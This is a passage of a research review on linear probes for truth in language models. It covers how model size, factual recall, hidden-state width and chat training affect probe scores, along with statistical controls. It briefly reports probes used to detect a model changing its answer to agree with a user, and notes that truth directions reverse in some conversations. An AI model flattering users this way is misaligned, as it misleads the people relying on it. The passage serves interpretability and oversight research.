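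There is almost no room for improvement on city facts, so whether they improve more than coin flips depends on how gains are measured. From Qwen 0.5B to Qwen 1.8B, accuracy rose more for coin flips (7.5 points) than for cities (4.2 points), but the error rate fell by almost two thirds for cities and only a fifth for coin flips. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several implicit steps, the same tests show gains of only 2 to 5 points within each of the three model families.

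Complex statements about the world could also gain more simply because the model knows more facts. Suppose that a model gets each part right with probability $q$, that its errors are independent, and that it combines the parts perfectly. The result for an XOR-like combination of $n$ parts is correct whenever the number of errors is even, which has probability

$$\frac{1+(2q-1)^n}{2}$$

| Accuracy on each part | XOR of two parts | Five parts |
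|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 98% | 96% | 91% |

An improvement of 8 points on single facts becomes 14 points on statements with two parts and 24 on statements with five, even though the model is no better at combining the parts. The trend that Bao and colleagues found for "and" and "or" has the same problem, since representing the parts more clearly would be enough to raise a probe's score on either form.

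Other results suggest that size helps less with the hardest statements. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions stopped transferring at the same level of difficulty in models from 2 to 9 billion parameters. Transfer remained a problem in every model for judging whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany, with or without an instruction to assess correctness. The largest model was only about four times the size of the smallest, so larger models might do better. In models trained from scratch on deduction, adding layers let them immediately answer deeper problems, but only when they also learned to write out derivations.

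For arguments, increasing model size improved the models' answers much more than the probes' scores. Villuri and colleagues' probes did almost as well on Qwen3-0.6B as on Qwen3-8B, but the smaller model's own answers were no better than guessing, largely because its threshold was misplaced. Among the models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones also tended to confuse validity with plausibility less, though not consistently.

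### Knowledge and training

A small model may fail to separate true statements from false ones because it hasn't learned the facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured factual recall separately by having each model complete 200 factual prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. It then trained linear probes on true and false statements from the same collection and tested them on held-out pairs.

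| Model | Width of hidden state | Facts recalled, out of 200 | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 55 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 64 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2,048 | 63 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 76 | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 72 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 85 | 0.903 |

Within both families, the larger general-purpose models recalled more facts and had higher probe scores. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a version for programming, the probe score followed factual knowledge rather than size. It has the same number of layers and width as Qwen2.5-3B, but its probe score was almost the same as that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which recalled about as many facts.

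One such model isn't enough to answer the question. The recall test also misses facts that a model has learned but doesn't output within eight tokens, and with 200 prompts, small differences in recall may be noise. Recall also predicts probe scores poorly across model families. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, recalled 75 facts, but its probe score was only 0.759, lower than that of the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

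A fairer comparison would test each model only on facts it knows. On 45 pairs of statements about common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.989, so a small model can score close to the maximum on simple statements when it knows the facts. The same restriction would make comparisons of compound statements much more informative, because any remaining difference would have to come from how the models combine the parts.

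The stage of training also matters. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the chat models built from them. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested whether the probes could detect when a model changed its answer to agree with a user.

| Llama model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
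| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

An almost ninefold difference in size changed the AUROC by at most 0.03, while chat training reduced it by 0.12 to 0.15. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model would mix the two effects. Researchers may also run larger models differently. Bao and colleagues stored numbers in an 8-bit format only for the 70-billion-parameter models, to fit them on their hardware.

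### Wider hidden states

Larger models usually have wider hidden states, which give a linear probe more weights to adjust. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 states how much this helps. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. There are $2^N$ ways to label them true or false, and a weighted sum with a threshold can produce

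$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of them. For four points in a plane this is $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 labellings. At the corners of a square, the two exceptions are XOR and its opposite. In three dimensions, the formula gives 16, so a probe can fit every labelling, including XOR.

The third dimension need not contain anything meaningful. Suppose random noise makes the third entry of the "both true" state 0.1 and leaves it at 0 in the other three. Then $a+b-20c$, where $c$ is the third entry, equals XOR for these four states. But for a new "both true" state whose third entry is 0, the score is 2 instead of 0, and the probe gets it wrong.

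Poulis and colleagues trained their probes for city facts on 1,116 statements, and the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have 4,096 entries. Whenever $N$ is at most $d+1$, the formula gives all $2^N$ labellings. A linear probe could therefore fit any assignment of "true" and "false" to the 1,116 statements, even a random one, and this also holds for their narrowest model, which has 2,304 entries. With 4,096 entries, the proportion of labellings that a probe can fit falls to one half at 8,194 statements. With the 8,192 entries of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it falls to one half at 16,386.

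Testing on held-out statements removes this advantage of wider models. Poulis and colleagues held out 478 city statements. With all the labels shuffled at random, a probe could still fit the training statements perfectly, but its accuracy on the held-out ones would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Capacity alone would therefore almost never produce held-out accuracy of 60%, let alone 99%.

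If researchers try every layer and report the best score, some of that score is luck, which an ordinary held-out test can miss. For the 45 pairs of common facts, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* repeated its whole procedure 200 times, each time choosing at random which statement in each pair to call true. The best AUROC in any layer averaged 0.588 instead of 0.5, and it was above 0.664 in 5% of the runs. With the real labels, it was 0.938, higher than in any of the 200 runs. Larger models often have more layers to choose from (36 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example), so selecting the best layer can favour them slightly. The effect is greatest when the data set is small.

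Neither control removes every effect of width. Hänni and colleagues suggest that XORs are a by-product of other computations. If so, a probe could decode them more accurately from a wider model than from a narrower one, including on held-out statements, even if neither model uses them. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, because the by-product does depend on the truth values.

Researchers could add two more controls by reducing every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions before training the probes, and by repeating the test on untrained models of each width. Bao and colleagues tested an untrained model, but only at one size and on single facts.

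A hidden state may also have less room than its number of entries implies. In the data Ying and colleagues collected from a 70-billion-parameter model, most of the variation lay along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. However, keeping only the most variable dimensions could discard faint features such as the XORs that Marks found, so the choice of dimensions would affect the result.

### Larger families and reasoning models

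For a property other than truth, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, carried out a much larger size comparison. They trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard people find mathematics and programming problems. Their score, $\rho$, is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, and they fitted the remaining gap to a power of the number of parameters $N$:

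$$1-\rho = C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For mathematics competition problems, scores rose from 0.82 to 0.89 with size, and the fit gave $\alpha=0.045$. A model ten times as large would then have a gap only 10% smaller, so a score of 0.82 would become about 0.84. This was one of the clearer trends, but size accounted for only 40% of the variation in the gap (on a logarithmic scale). The other 60% came from differences such as model family and training. For difficulty labels based on how often language models solve a problem, size accounted for 12%.

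With 60 models, a trend can be visible despite such differences. The comparisons for truth use two to fourteen models, often from several families, so one unusual model can create or hide a trend.

Some of the 60 models were trained to reason at length before answering, but this made little difference to the probes' scores. On mathematics problems, the best score was 0.884, for a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.880 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On programming problems, the DeepSeek model scored 0.798, slightly below Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 0.812. These scores don't measure whether reasoning training affects representations of logical truth. Poulis and colleagues name both reasoning models and larger models as gaps in their tests, and Bao and colleagues could not test models above 70 billion parameters.

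Truth directions are less stable in larger models during some conversations. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B, during a conversation about a chatbot's consciousness, also appeared clearly in the 12-billion-parameter model, but there was little reliable change in the 4-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3-14B, scores for factual and ethical questions reversed within a few turns when an "opposite day" was announced in the conversation.

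The smaller Gemma model may be worse at keeping track of what a conversation implies. If so, the same ability that helps larger models with complex statements would also make their hidden states depend more on context. A probe trained on isolated sentences could then become less reliable in long conversations as models grow, while its scores on new isolated sentences improve.
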